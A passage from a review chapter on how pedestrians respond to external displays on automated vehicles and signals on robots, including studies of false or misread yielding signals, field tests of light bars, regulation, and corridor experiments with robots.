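Because the display is always right, these experiments also cannot distinguish careful participants from overreliant ones. Both cross safely, and the overreliant ones may even score better because checking takes time. The seven people who set off before Lau and colleagues' van began to brake helped make the pulsing light look effective, but they would have been in danger if the light had been wrong.

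## Experiments in which the vehicle's display is wrong, silent or misread

Trials in which the display fails can show which people check it against the car's movement and which simply follow it. Such trials would be dangerous with a real car at normal speed, so most of the evidence comes from simulators and videos.

### The Leeds experiment

The fullest account comes from the University of Leeds simulator study by Kaleefathullah and colleagues. Its mix of lit and unlit cars was the earlier example of how much a light can add to a prediction. Sixty students and university employees, aged 18 to 35, stood beside a single-lane road in a room-sized simulator while a car came round a bend. They could walk about and see their own bodies.

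Each person faced 50 approaches, made up of four blocks of 12 and a failure trial after each of the last two blocks. When a car yielded, its light came on one second before braking began for the early group and one second after for the late group, by which time the car had slowed by 8 to 11 km/h. The researchers expected the false signal to mislead more people in the early group, who had grown used to seeing the light before they could check it against any braking.

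In both failure trials, the light came on but the car kept its speed. In the first, almost everyone had walked to the kerb and stopped, and some people set off as soon as the light came on. A few of them noticed that the car wasn't slowing and stepped back, but others were more than a metre into the road when it arrived, and it hit them. Ten of the 28 people analysed in the early group and nine of the 25 in the late group (36% of each) were on the road as the car passed. Only four of these 53 people had been on the road as a car passed in any of the 12 earlier approaches in which it drove on with its light off. People therefore seem to have stepped out because of the light rather than general carelessness.

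Surprisingly, the late group did no better. In every earlier approach with a light, the car had already been slowing for a second when the light came on, so these participants could have noticed that the braking was missing. Over a third of them apparently either never used the braking as a cue or had stopped looking for it. Both groups saw the false light at the same distance, so the experiment compared what people had learned from early and late signals. It doesn't show that a late false signal is as dangerous as an early one.

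The researchers told participants in the consent form that a lit car was yielding and that an unlit car might or might not yield, apparently without warning them that the light could be wrong. The instructions did ask participants to decide according to the car's yielding behaviour, but someone who stepped out in front of a lit car was following a rule that the researchers had given them and that had always held until then. Kaleefathullah and colleagues call this misuse, meaning uncritical reliance on the display, but it was at least partly obedience to what participants had been told.

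The figures leave out seven of the 60 participants, who were on the road or had already crossed it in more than six of the 18 approaches in which the car did not yield. Some had walked straight in front of the car, which the researchers considered unrealistic. The exclusion is reasonable, but it depended partly on behaviour in the two failure trials, and it removed five people from the late group and only two from the early one. Kaleefathullah and colleagues report generally the same results with everyone included.

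The second failure came 13 approaches after the first. This time nobody in the early group was on the road, compared with five of the 25 in the late group. The difference was statistically significant and the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. They suggest that the early group had learned to wait a moment after the light came on and look for braking, whereas the late group had too little time to do this and still benefit from the light. That can only be part of the explanation, because the late group also stepped out later after the first failure than before it. The researchers want the effect replicated.

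### Other false signals

People do not always follow a false signal. In *Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles*, Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz (2019) asked 18 people aged 18 to 80 to cross a virtual road 12 times. The car's display showed a green person if it was going to stop and a yellow hand if it wasn't. For nine participants, the display showed the wrong symbol once, on the ninth approach, and all nine stayed on the pavement.

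This is weaker evidence of caution than it looks. The type of mismatch between the display and the car's behavior alternated between participants, so about half of the nine saw a yellow hand on a car that stopped. They waited because they followed the display, even with a stationary car in front of them. Only four or five people saw a green person on a car that kept going. If each of them had been as likely to step out as the Leeds participants, there would still have been an 11% to 17% chance that none of them did.

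Holländer and colleagues also asked all participants afterwards whether the car had behaved as expected. Seven of the nine who had seen a mismatch between the display and the car's behaviour answered yes, and nobody told the experimenter that the display was wrong. A company that relied on pedestrians to report faulty displays might therefore hear about very few of them.

A false signal reassured people in a larger experiment from the German Aerospace Center, which later ran the test-track study with the van. Lau, Jipp and Oehl (2022), in *Toward a Holistic Communication Approach to an Automated Vehicle's Communication With Pedestrians*, showed 149 people online a smaller and a larger automated vehicle in a space that vehicles and pedestrians share. Each vehicle had no light, a steady band of light or a changing one that signalled yielding. People felt safer with the changing light when the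 vehicle yielded, and also when it did not yield and the signal was false.

Someone at a computer risks nothing by feeling safe, and someone who feels safe might still not step out. Lau and colleagues also cite an experiment by Dey and colleagues that found the opposite. When the car's movement contradicted its light, people based their willingness to cross mainly on the movement. Lau and colleagues suggest that people can either weigh all the evidence or go by whatever is most noticeable, and that traffic often leaves too little time to weigh everything. This would fit the Leeds result, where the car arrived less than three seconds after its light came on. But none of these experiments varied only the time available, so the explanation remains a guess.

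Errors were rare in the experiments at Leeds and by Holländer and colleagues, but common in *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians' Trust* (Hensch, Kreißig and colleagues, 2022). In that study, 36 people watched videos of a car approaching at 15 km/h in a car park, as if they were about to walk across an empty parking space. A steady light bar on the windscreen meant that the car was driving itself, and a sweeping one meant that it would let the pedestrian cross. The display was correct in 18 approaches, then wrong in six of the next 18.

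In three of the six, the light swept but the car drove straight past, which put nobody in danger. In the other three, the light stayed steady and so failed to announce that the car would turn into the space the pedestrian wanted to cross, which was the more dangerous error. Participants gave ratings only at the end of each block, so the ratings cannot be used to separate the effects of the two errors.

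### How trust and crossing recover

Trust falls sharply after a false signal. At Leeds, average trust in the failure trials was between 1.6 and 2.4 out of 10, and average perceived risk was between 7.8 and 8.9. Both had mostly returned to their earlier levels by the next approach. Holländer and colleagues found the same pattern in participants' ratings of safety, trust and confidence. Seven of their nine participants hesitated when the display didn't match the car's behaviour, but there were only one or two hesitations in the three approaches that followed.

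Repeated errors seem to do more damage. In the car-park experiment, average trust was 4.75 out of 7 before participants used the display, rose to 5.32 after the block without errors, and fell to 4.04 after the block with six errors. Participants' feeling of safety fell from 5.69 to 4.22. Hensch and colleagues ended the experiment there, so their results do not show how long trust would have taken to recover.

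In *Should automated vehicles communicate their state or intent?*, Eisele, Kraus and colleagues (2025) had participants watch videos of an approaching automated car, indicate when they would start to cross, and repeatedly report how much they trusted the car. Trust dropped sharply after the car failed to yield. In the following trials, crossing behaviour recovered quickly, but trust took longer.

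The Leeds results only partly agree. In the block after the first failure, both groups stepped out later than they had in the block before it. The early group's trust also remained lower, but the late group's fall in trust was no longer statistically significant. The results may differ because the Leeds participants had walked in front of a life-sized car, and it hit some of them, while the others had watched a video.

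A quick recovery of trust does not by itself show overreliance. As the earlier arithmetic showed, one false signal after 18 true ones should lower a person's estimate of the light's reliability only modestly. The error should make them check the car before stepping out, but trust ratings are poor evidence of whether they do. A person could sensibly rate the car as highly as before and still wait an extra second to see it brake.

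Findings about age need the same caution. Hensch and colleagues compared 19 people aged 23 to 38 with 17 aged 65 to 77. The older group trusted the display more throughout (5.17 versus 4.29 on average), and their opinion of its usefulness fell less after the errors. The researchers interpret this as a tendency towards overreliance. However, trust fell by about as much in both groups, and the paper reports ratings but no results on when people decided to cross. If older people do rely too much on the display, they are in more danger, because they generally take longer to react and to get out of the way.

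### Errors without a malfunction

A display can mislead people even when it works as its designers intended. A yielding signal, for example, is true only for the person the car is yielding to, though others may see it too. Eisele and Petzoldt (2023) point out that the message of a front brake light, which lights up when the car slows down, is true for everyone who sees it, including other drivers. A display of the car's state therefore seems safer in this respect.

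Pedestrians want to know what the car will do next, and tend to interpret whatever it displays as a sign of that. Eisele, Kraus and colleagues compared a state display meaning "I am braking" with an intent display meaning "I intend to yield to you". Both worked well when the car was yielding. But when the car slowed down for some other reason and showed the state display, participants repeatedly took it to mean that the car would yield. Their ratings of the two displays did not differ, so a manufacturer that chose between them by asking people which they preferred would not have learned that one was more misleading.

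Lee, Sidorov and colleagues (2024), in *Hello, is it me you're Stopping for?*, studied a similar ambiguity with 30 people in virtual reality. Participants decided whether to cross between two cars approaching from their right, while a queue waited at a red light 34 metres to their left. The second car always slowed down, either to yield to the participant (24 of every 30 approaches) or to join the queue (the other six).

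The car showed no display, a slowly pulsing cyan band around its windscreen, or three flashes of its headlights. Each display came on whenever the car began to brake, whatever the reason. The researchers did not tell participants what the lights meant. But British drivers commonly flash their headlights to give way, although the official rules of the road don't allow it, so that signal already had a meaning for many participants.

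Most people crossed either as soon as the gap opened, with the car about 40 metres away, or once the car had almost stopped. The display mattered mainly between those two points, when it was hard to tell why the car was braking. The percentages below are for crossings that began when the car was 39 to 6 metres away.

| | No display | Pulsing band | Flashing headlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car yielding to the pedestrian | 21% | 21% | 34% |
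| Car slowing for the queue | 11% | 7% | 17% |

People could partly tell from the car's movement whether it was yielding, since it braked harder when it was. The headlights raised the share of crossings by more than half whether or not the car was yielding. They made people more willing to cross but no better at telling whether the car was stopping for them. The unfamiliar band had no clear effect, which suggests that people must attach some meaning to a signal before it can mislead them.

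There were 14 collisions, all with cars slowing for the queue, and 11 involved the flashing headlights. The difference was statistically significant, but five people accounted for all 14 collisions. The researchers had also excluded a sixth person, whom the car hit in 17 of the 18 approaches when it was heading for the queue. The experiment is good evidence that a familiar signal can be dangerous, but it doesn't reliably show how often the signal would hurt anyone.

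Nine of the 11 headlight collisions happened in the first two approaches of a block in which the car was slowing for the queue. Over repeated trials, participants also waited longer before crossing in front of a yielding car with flashing headlights. They seem to have learned that they could not rely on the signal alone. Lee and colleagues cite a similar difference between countries. Malaysian drivers, who see more unreliable turn indicators, pay more attention to how other cars move, while British drivers rely heavily on the indicators. People evidently adjust to unreliable signals, but in traffic they may have collisions while they are learning.

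### What an unlit display means

When people expect a yielding car to light up, they take a dark display as a warning that the car will not yield. Eisele, Kraus and colleagues found that when either of their displays stayed off, it drew participants' attention to the car's failure to yield. But a pedestrian cannot tell whether a display is dark because the car will not stop or because the lamp has failed.

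A designer could avoid the ambiguity by giving the car a separate signal for "not yielding". In a video study with 25 people, *Investigating the Need for Explicit Communication of Non-Yielding Intent through eHMIs* compared explicit and implicit ways of communicating this. Both worked better than no display. An explicit signal also means that a dark display no longer has to stand for a decision, but it adds another light to the street.

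Displays may also change how people behave towards cars that don't have them. *Equipping Vehicles with Novel eHMIs Potentially Changes How Pedestrians Interact with Vehicles* (2023) describes a video experiment in which the proportion of cars with front brake lights varied between groups. This proportion affected people's willingness to cross in front of cars without the lights, whether or not those cars were yielding. The effect changed direction depending on how far away the car was, so it can't be explained just by people becoming warier of cars without the lights, which should have made them less willing to cross at every distance.

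Eisele (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about ordinary cars with human drivers in a five-study doctoral dissertation, *Effects of Novel eHMIs on Pedestrian-Vehicle Interactions*. Exposure to displays also changed how people behaved towards these cars. The size of the change depended on how common displays were and varied considerably from person to person. Pedestrians could, for example, start to respond differently to an older car's ordinary braking even though the car hasn't changed. An experiment that tests only the car with the display will miss this effect.

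The meaning of silence becomes more complicated when the car decides for itself whether a pedestrian needs a signal. Sun, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition*, designed a display that stays blank unless the car and the pedestrian seem to have conflicting intentions, because both want to go first or both are waiting for the other. The system infers these intentions from their speeds and distances, using a classifier that the researchers trained on 275 real encounters. It then calculates a cooperation score:

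score = v(1 − p) + p(1 − v)

Here v and p, each between 0 and 1, represent how strongly the vehicle and the pedestrian seem inclined to go first. If v is 0.95 and p is 0.05, the score is about 0.91, which is above the threshold of 0.9, so the display stays blank. If both are 0.8, the score is 0.32, and the display shows WALK or DON'T WALK, depending on what the vehicle is going to do.

Thirty-two people tried the display in virtual reality. When the car was yielding, they started to cross 4.8 seconds after first looking at it, compared with 5.4 seconds with a display that always came on at 25 metres and 6.9 seconds with no display. They also reported paying more attention to their surroundings than with the fixed-distance display. When the car was not yielding, the display showed DON'T WALK in 17 of the 32 trials and stayed blank in the other 15.

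Under the system's rules, a blank display means roughly "carry on with what you are doing". It means the car will drive past a person who is waiting but yield to one who is setting off, so it can have opposite meanings for two people standing next to each other. Each meaning is correct only if the system has correctly judged that person's intention, which its classifier did about 95% of the time. If it mistakes someone who is about to step out for someone who is waiting, a car that is driving on may give that person no warning.

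Sun and colleagues measured safety by the difference between the times at which a pedestrian and a car would reach the point where their paths cross. When the automated car drove on, this margin was significantly smaller with the selective display than with the fixed-distance one, which the researchers attribute to the smaller number of warnings. The average margin from a second car, in the other lane, was larger with the selective display (3.25 seconds versus 2.86), perhaps because people were looking at the display less. Fewer signals may therefore make a pedestrian safer from other traffic but less safe from the automated car when it gives no signal.

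### Five ways a display can mislead

These experiments suggest five kinds of misleading display, each with a different cause and therefore a different remedy.

| Kind | What goes wrong | Closest experiment | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | The car signals that it will yield but never planned to | Failure trials by Kaleefathullah and colleagues and by Holländer and colleagues | Training people to check the car's movement |
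| Outdated | The signal was true when it appeared, but the plan has changed | None directly | Later signals, and cancelling them when the plan changes |
| Meant for someone else | The car is stopping, but for another person or for traffic ahead | Flashing headlights in Lee and colleagues' experiment | Teaching people that a signal may not be for them |
| True but misread | "Braking" looks like "yielding to you" | State display in Eisele, Kraus and colleagues' experiment | Showing intent instead of state |
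| Absent | The display is dark and people cannot tell why | Selective display by Sun and colleagues | An explicit signal for "not yielding" |

The distinctions matter more to engineers than to pedestrians, who may see the same thing in several of these cases. When a car approaches with its lamp lit but doesn't slow down, as at Leeds, the lamp may be broken, the car's plan may have changed, or the car may be stopping for somebody further along. Finding out which would require a record of what the car planned and when. Without one, an engineer might replace a working lamp. A software agent's plausible but wrong plan poses a similar problem, because the person reading it cannot see where the error arose.

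Kaleefathullah and colleagues and Holländer and colleagues both recommend training, but neither experiment tested it. Training can cover even errors that nobody can trace, because a person who waits for the car to slow down is protected against all of them. The closest evidence comes from the early group at Leeds, who stayed off the road at the second failure after experiencing the first, but an explanation might be much less memorable than a near miss. People who always wait to see the car brake also lose much of the benefit of an early signal.

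Timing involves the same compromise. A later signal is less likely to go out of date and easier to check against the braking, but it saves less time. The late-signal group at Leeds was also no more careful than the early-signal group at the first failure. Cancelling an outdated signal, as Habibovic and colleagues' light bar could, avoids losing that time, but it helps only people who are still on the kerb or can get back to it. The experiments with false signals did not include a cancelled signal.

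Showing intent instead of state prevents people from mistaking ordinary braking for an offer to yield. But an intent signal can still mislead if the vehicle is yielding to only one of the people on the pavement. A display that points to a particular pedestrian, like the directional light on the windscreen, might solve this if it also works when several people are waiting.

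## What happened on real roads

The benefits of a display on a car are harder to find on a street than in a simulator. On a street, the car competes with everything else for people's attention.

### The hidden driver

Few researchers have a driverless car they can send into traffic, so most imitate one using the Wizard of Oz method, in which a person drives an ordinary car while hidden under a cover that looks like an empty seat. Ford (2017) called its cover a "seat suit". It was convincing enough that a "driverless" van in Arlington, Virginia, caused a stir online before people learned that it had a driver (Axios, *Undercover 'driverless' car tests light signals for pedestrians*, 2017).

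With this method, researchers can observe people who don't know they are in a study. But the pedestrians are responding to a human driver's braking, and an automated car may brake differently. A person usually operates the display as well, so these studies can't show whether an automated car's display would match its plan.

Using a car that really drives itself solves only part of this. In *Peeking Ahead of the Field Study* (2026), 20 people in Japan met an automated vehicle that either stopped or drove past. The researchers had decided beforehand which it would do, and one of them operated the display.

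### Crossing as usual

For *The Case for Implicit External Human-Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicles*, Moore, Currano and colleagues (2019) put a car with a hidden driver and no display into everyday traffic. The car surprised some pedestrians, and others did not notice that it seemed driverless, but all of them crossed in front of it. The researchers concluded that a car's movement may be enough in routine encounters.

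Moore and colleagues' study is a useful check on what people say they would do. In the earlier experiment with a dummy steering wheel, many pedestrians said they would not cross in front of a driverless car. The pedestrians Moore and colleagues observed did cross, though some hadn't realised there was anything to worry about.

The study did not test a display, so it does not show whether one would have helped. People might have crossed sooner or felt surer with one. An earlier hidden-driver study by Rothenbücher and colleagues suggests that people can manage without a signal and still want one. *Go Ahead, Please!* (Loew and colleagues, 2022) reports that pedestrians in that earlier study seemed to base their decisions solely on the car's movement, but wished for a clear sign that the car had detected them.

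### Displays that people overlooked

Cefkin, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-methods Research to Examine External HMI for Highly Automated Vehicles*, used busy city streets to test a light strip that showed an automated vehicle's intention. De Winter and Dodou report that pedestrians often did not notice it. But in interviews afterwards, most participants liked the idea and said they would pay more attention to the display if they were more used to it.

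Ford's van had a light bar above the windscreen. Two white lights moving from side to side meant the van was yielding, a steady light meant it was driving itself, and rapid blinking meant it was about to set off. According to VentureBeat, the test covered 2,000 miles of road while cameras recorded people's reactions. John Shutko of Ford and colleagues reported in 2018 that pedestrians did not glance at the vehicle more often when it had a display than when it had none.

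Counting glances cannot show whether the display was useful, because pedestrians already look at an approaching car to judge its speed and could read the light in the same glance. A display that attracted extra glances might even be worse, because it would draw attention away from other traffic. Ford also reported, according to Smart Cities Dive, that its signals did not encourage unsafe behaviour, but this is reassuring only if people noticed the signals.

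People who do notice a light may not understand it. In a follow-up to the Ford test, participants stood on a street corner and watched a mix of vehicles, some with the light bar. They needed about two encounters to work out one of the three patterns, and between five and ten to learn all three. Hensch, Neumann and colleagues (2019) showed a similar set of roof lights to passers-by in a parking area at Chemnitz University of Technology (*Effects of a light-based communication approach as an external HMI*). The passers-by understood the lights poorly and only partly trusted them, though they thought lights on automated vehicles were useful in general.

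People often view displays more favourably than the evidence of their benefits justifies. In a field study by Forke and colleagues, summarised by de Winter and Dodou, 30 people met an automated shuttle that displayed its intention and its awareness of other road users. Twenty-five called such communication necessary or at least helpful, but only 16 said it made the shuttle easier to understand or predict.

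Long exposure does not seem to make people dislike the displays. Monzel and colleagues fitted front brake lights to 102 vehicles at an airport for three and a half months, then surveyed and interviewed 197 staff who had encountered them. On a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (very often), staff rated how often they had good experiences at 3.35 on average, and bad ones at 1.99. But a front brake light shows a vehicle's current state, so the result may not apply to displays that announce what a vehicle will do next.

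### Two field experiments with closer measurements

Loew and colleagues told 30 people, mostly students, that they were testing the accuracy of GPS tracking. As the participants walked a set route on the premises of the Technical University of Munich, a seemingly driverless BMW approached at 20 km/h and stopped for them. This happened 12 times, three times with each of three displays and three times with none:

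| Display | What it was meant to convey | Average time before setting off |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 2.30 s |
| Lit segment that followed the pedestrian | "I saw you" | 1.71 s |
| Pulsing band and a lamp aimed at the pedestrian | "I'm letting you go ahead" and "I saw you" | 1.54 s |
| Pulsing band | "I'm letting you go ahead" | 1.41 s |

The times are measured from the moment the car began to brake, when a co-driver also switched on the display from a tablet. Times were significantly shorter with both versions that included the pulsing band than with no display. The lit segment did not shorten them significantly, perhaps because people still had to work out whether a car that had detected them would also stop.

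The car stopped every time, so participants could have learned to cross regardless of the display. But the displays appeared in random order, and such learning should have reduced the differences between displays. A bigger concern is that the researchers could not use the recordings from one of the two crossing points, and the analysis of crossing times appears to cover only 23 people.

It is also unclear how much the band helped people predict the stop. The car began braking 7 metres from the participant and stopped 4 metres away. If it braked evenly, it would have taken about 1.1 seconds to stop, so even with the pulsing band, the average participant would have set off after the car had stopped. The band may have mainly reassured people that the stopped car would not start moving again.

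When asked, 21 of 29 participants said they had always felt adequately informed about what the car would do next. Sixteen people mentioned its braking as a reason and 11 mentioned the display. Only 13 had noticed the lamp, and three took it for a camera.

Loew and colleagues summarise earlier tests of the same lights, which had mixed results. In a BMW simulator, the pulsing band led people to cross sooner only if they had been taught what it meant. On a test track in Turin, the lights did not seem to affect crossing decisions, although the lit segment appeared to make people more confident.

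Joisten, Theobald and Abendroth (2022), in *Pedestrians’ Crossing Decisions While Interacting With Automated Vehicles*, studied how people's crossing decisions change with experience. They recruited 21 people aged 21 to 26 for three sessions over five days. Participants stood in a controlled outdoor area and held down a button for as long as they felt safe to cross in front of an approaching car. One group saw a constant light that meant the car was driving itself. The other group saw that light plus a segment that lit up on the side nearest them and pulsed if the car was going to yield.

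The results cover only 17 people, seven in the first group and ten in the second. One person dropped out, and the researchers excluded three others because they had learned about the hidden driver.

When the car yielded, participants in the first session felt safe for 79% of the measured approach with the constant light and 81% with the pulsing one. By the third session, these figures had risen to 87% and 84%. The type of display had no significant effect. When the car did not yield, nobody in either group felt safe once it was less than 10 metres away, so the display did not override what they could see of the car's movement.

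The graphs suggest a difference at close range. By the third session, people with the pulsing display felt safe in every trial once a yielding car was within 10 metres, while some with the constant light still released the button at around 5 metres. Joisten and colleagues conclude that announcing the car's intention is especially valuable at short distances and low speeds. They did not test this difference separately, and with so few people in each group it could be chance. But their main measure would dilute any benefit near the end of the approach, because it covered the distance from 40 metres to 2 metres and the pulsing began only at about 22 metres.

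### Why there is no overall figure

Tran and colleagues considered a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of many studies, for their review of 620 publications, but decided that it was not feasible. Researchers use the same name for measures that they calculate differently, their settings range from virtual reality to public roads, and many papers leave out the size of the effect or report only qualitative findings. An average of such results would depend heavily on which kinds of study it included.

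Studies of real roads would have little influence on that average anyway. Of the 563 publications mainly about external displays, Tran and colleagues counted ten on real deployments or on-road tests and 14 on malfunctions, misleading signals and similar problems.

They also cite Rouchitsas and Alm's observation that virtual reality studies tend to give clear, positive results, while physical prototypes and hidden-driver studies give more varied and sometimes inconclusive ones. Part of the difference may come from what researchers measure, since laboratory studies often use reaction times and accuracy, while studies in real traffic often rely on ratings.

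Displays can still help when the car is real. The pulsing band in Munich saved about 0.9 seconds, about the same as the average gain in the virtual-reality experiment with four displays. However, the Munich participants waited at marked points while an experimenter with a walkie-talkie timed the car's arrival, whereas Cefkin and colleagues tested their display on a busy street, where much else competed for people's attention. Attention may therefore explain more of the gap than the difference between a virtual car and a real one.

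### What companies have put on the road

Tran and colleagues describe the path from research to regulation as a funnel. Researchers and car designers have proposed animated eyes, smiles, projected zebra crossings and talking cars. Companies have mostly deployed simpler lights and sounds. Rules and standards are narrower still, mainly covering the colour, position and pattern of lamps.

Companies need robust, affordable equipment, and older lighting rules restrict what they can install, so this narrowing is not evidence that the surviving signals work best. In the United States and Canada, for example, general vehicle regulations limit the colours and flashing patterns of exterior lamps. A United Nations regulation allows vehicles to project only white symbols onto the road.

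The signals that remain also differ from those in most experiments. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in the United States, added roof displays to its cars in 2020 to help riders find the right one. By 2023, the displays could also warn that pedestrians were crossing or people were getting in or out, and alert cyclists that a door was about to open. Mercedes-Benz's turquoise lamps show only that automated driving is on. De Winter and Dodou point out that such a signal could save a person in the driver's seat from being fined for using a phone.

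| Signal | What it shows | Can people tell from the car's movement? |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo rider identifier | Which car a rider has booked | No |
| Waymo door warning | A door is about to open | No |
| Mercedes-Benz turquoise lamps | Automated driving is on | Not reliably |
| Yielding light in most experiments | The car will stop for a pedestrian | Usually, once it brakes |

The deployed signals mostly give information that the car's movement cannot. Experiments have mostly tested a message that the movement soon confirms, so any benefit is smaller and briefer. A software agent's next step may be more like a car door opening, because there is often nothing to see until it happens.

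In China, Baidu Apollo and Pony.ai appear to rely mainly on their cars' movement to signal intent. Tran and colleagues found no public record of either company widely deploying a dedicated display. They searched only English-language publications and note that Chinese deployments are sparsely documented, so they may have missed some displays. Another Chinese company, WeRide, uses an ordinary horn, which fits local traffic habits.

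Tran and colleagues' 2026 review found only one country, Singapore, with a binding law in force written specifically for automated vehicles. It covers lights that show when a vehicle is driving itself. China had drafted but not finalized a standard for similar lights, and the engineering body SAE had a recommended practice for them. All three concern lights that show the vehicle's current state, whereas most of the experimental evidence that displays lead people to cross earlier comes from displays of intent. In the German Aerospace Center's test-track experiment, a constant light showing that the vehicle was driving itself did not lead people to cross sooner.

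### Whether movement is enough

Most of these results fit the sceptics' view that people get enough information from a car's movement. In Moore and colleagues' study, pedestrians crossed without a display, and in Loew and colleagues' study, more participants mentioned braking than lights. Loew and colleagues also cite an experiment by Clamann and colleagues in which displays influenced the crossing decisions of only 12% of participants.

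But a display could be useful in a few ambiguous encounters and still make almost no difference on average. If one encounter in 20 is ambiguous and a display saves two seconds in each of those, the average saving is only 0.1 seconds. Crossing times in the Munich experiment varied by about a second from person to person, so a study with 30 participants would almost certainly fail to detect that saving.

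De Winter and Dodou cite an analysis of 56 crashes at intersections between vehicles and pedestrians or cyclists. In 36 of them, the pedestrian or cyclist had seen the vehicle but misjudged the situation, for example by assuming that the driver had seen them. The vehicle's movement had not been enough for them to judge the situation correctly. A display might not have prevented these crashes either, because a vehicle that has failed to detect someone cannot warn that person of its failure.

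Tran and colleagues argue that researchers should ask when displays help, whom they help and which designs work, instead of whether displays are necessary in general. They compare displays to the sounds and vibrations at pedestrian crossings that let blind people know when to cross. These were controversial at first, even among organisations of blind people. Many argued that visual signals were enough for most pedestrians, which was true but was a poor reason to deny sounds and vibrations to people who needed them.

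Displays seem more likely to be useful occasionally than to add nothing, but the field evidence for this is thin and rests largely on a difference in Joisten and colleagues' graphs. Simulator experiments provide better support, because displays in them mattered most when braking was hard to interpret. It is also too easy to explain away every disappointing result by saying that the encounters were not ambiguous enough. A fair test would define the ambiguous cases in advance, such as a car creeping forward or slowing for somebody else, and compare them with routine ones.

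Such a test would also need people who have had time to get used to the display. A light can neither help nor mislead pedestrians who overlook it. If Cefkin and colleagues' participants were right that they would pay more attention with practice, both the benefits and the risk of overreliance could grow as displays become common.

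## Experiments with robots that share a floor or a workbench

A robot in an office corridor moves at walking pace or slower and may meet the same people every day. A misunderstanding there usually ends in an awkward stop rather than an injury. Some robot experiments also measure what people think the machine will do next, which vehicle experiments mostly leave out.

### Naming a four-legged robot's next action

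*Do Robots Need Body Language?* (Cohen, Bharath and colleagues, 2026) reports an online study with 210 participants. The researchers, most of them at the MIT Media Lab, filmed the four-legged robot Spot at a crosswalk, turning, passing a pedestrian and starting to move. They made 78 clips of about ten seconds each. Each participant watched ten, predicted the robot's next action from six options after each clip, and rated their confidence and trust from 1 to 7.

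In some clips the robot gave no signal. In others it moved its body (leaning, crouching or reaching out a limb), lit a directional light, displayed a phrase such as "TURNING LEFT", or played the same phrase aloud.

| Signal | Correct answers | Average confidence (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 14% | 4.7 |
| Body movement | about 44% | 4.2 |
| Lights | about 58% | Not significantly different from no signal |
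| Speech | about 82% | Above 5.5 |
| Text | about 88% | Above 5.5 |

The 14% is no better than guessing, since picking one of six options at random would be right 17% of the time. The design of the clips probably explains this, because the robot followed the same basic path within each situation whatever the signal. A robot about to turn left would have looked much like one about to turn right. The baseline therefore shows how little these clips revealed without a signal, not that people are generally bad at reading robots. Other motion, such as a car braking, reveals much more.

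The top score also overstates how well the display works, because someone who has just read "TURNING LEFT" only has to pick "Turn Left" from a list. The result shows that people noticed the text and believed it. A display can't work without that, but it is fairly easy to achieve in a short video.

People's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. Without a signal, they were right about one time in seven but moderately confident. Body movement tripled their accuracy but made them slightly less confident. Combining two explicit signals that agreed, such as text and speech, raised confidence to about 6.1 but did not make people more accurate than the better single signals did. If a designer asked people whether they needed a display, they might therefore say they were managing well without one.

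In the conflict clips, the robot's signals contradicted each other. For example, the text indicated a right turn while the body twisted to the left. People were less confident than when the signals agreed, especially if the body contradicted an explicit signal. However, they were no less confident than people who saw no signal, and trust fell only slightly.

These participants could see that at least one signal had to be wrong, yet they felt about as sure as people who had no information to go on. A single false message would probably feel as convincing as a true one, since nothing contradicts it until the robot acts. But the participants risked nothing by being wrong, so we can't tell from their ratings whether they would have stepped in front of the robot.

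Other features of the study favour text and speech. The researchers enlarged the display in the videos and introduced participants to the signals beforehand with a diagram. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that online video may overestimate how well explicit signals work in person. They also tested only one robot and had not optimised its body movements to be easy to interpret.

### Meeting a robot in a corridor

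Lights did much worse when people had to walk towards the robot. Hart, Mirsky and colleagues (2019), in *Unclogging Our Arteries*, asked each participant to walk once down a corridor while a robot came the other way. At four metres apart, the robot signalled a move to its left with either a blinking light strip or an animated head that turned on a screen. It began to move over at 2.75 metres. North American pedestrians usually keep to the right, so the robot's move put it in their way. In preliminary tests of this behaviour, every encounter ended in a conflict, meaning that person and robot came within a metre of each other.

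With the lights, all 11 participants still came into conflict with the robot, compared with 8 of 16 with the turning head. The groups were small, partly because the researchers had to exclude 11 other people, eight of them after a software failure. Even so, the lights clearly failed, although they imitated a car's turn signal, which the participants presumably understood.

Timing may be part of the reason. At an ordinary walking pace, a person covers the 1.25 metres between the signal and the robot's move in about a second. But *Passive Demonstrations of Light-Based Robot Signals for Improved Human Interpretability* (Fernandez, John and colleagues, 2018) reports an earlier experiment in which the lights also failed, even though the robot signalled at seven metres. People understood the lights only after the robot had made one turn in front of them with the lights blinking, though nobody told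 them this was a demonstration. Pedestrians in the directional-light experiment similarly learned to trust a car's light from a few truthful examples.

Hart and colleagues also tested a false signal, using people instead of robots. Two of the researchers walked towards strangers in a university hallway, sometimes looking the opposite way from where they were going. When the researcher looked the wrong way, she and the stranger collided, brushed past each other or had to sidestep in 36 of 73 encounters (49%), compared with 13 of 43 (30%) when she looked where she was going. The difference was only just statistically significant, and the observer who recorded these conflicts was another author. Still, the result suggests that a misleading cue can cause such conflicts even when the other person's path is in plain view.

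A robot can also show its intent by moving over early, but this helps only if it shows the right part of that intent. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026), Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis compared five ways of steering a robot down a corridor two metres wide. One made the robot's destination clear, three made clear which side it would pass on, and one did neither. The 45 participants walked back and forth, placing stickers at each end, while the robot came towards them at 0.33 metres per second.

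The researchers measured how many seconds before their closest point the person and the robot were already on course to pass at a comfortable distance. This was 1.2 to 1.6 seconds for the versions that showed the passing side, 0.3 seconds for the version that showed nothing, and 0.1 seconds for the version that showed its destination. The robot was obviously heading for the far end of the corridor, so making its destination clearer didn't help people. Similarly, a software agent that announces "finishing the report" tells a co-author less than one that announces which paragraph it will change next.

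Better understanding may not explain the whole gain. The versions that showed which side the robot would pass on also did more of the avoiding, and participants did not rate them significantly higher for how easy it was to tell where the robot was going. The researchers also added the timing measure after the main analysis.

A second group of 45 people did the same task while listening to a recording and answering questions about it on a phone. The two passing-side versions tested again still settled the encounter earlier than the version that showed nothing, at 1.8 and 2.4 seconds before the closest point compared with 0.8. But participants no longer rated the versions differently. Unlike a written message, which people have to read, movement can evidently help those who are paying little attention to the robot.

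### Showing the planned path

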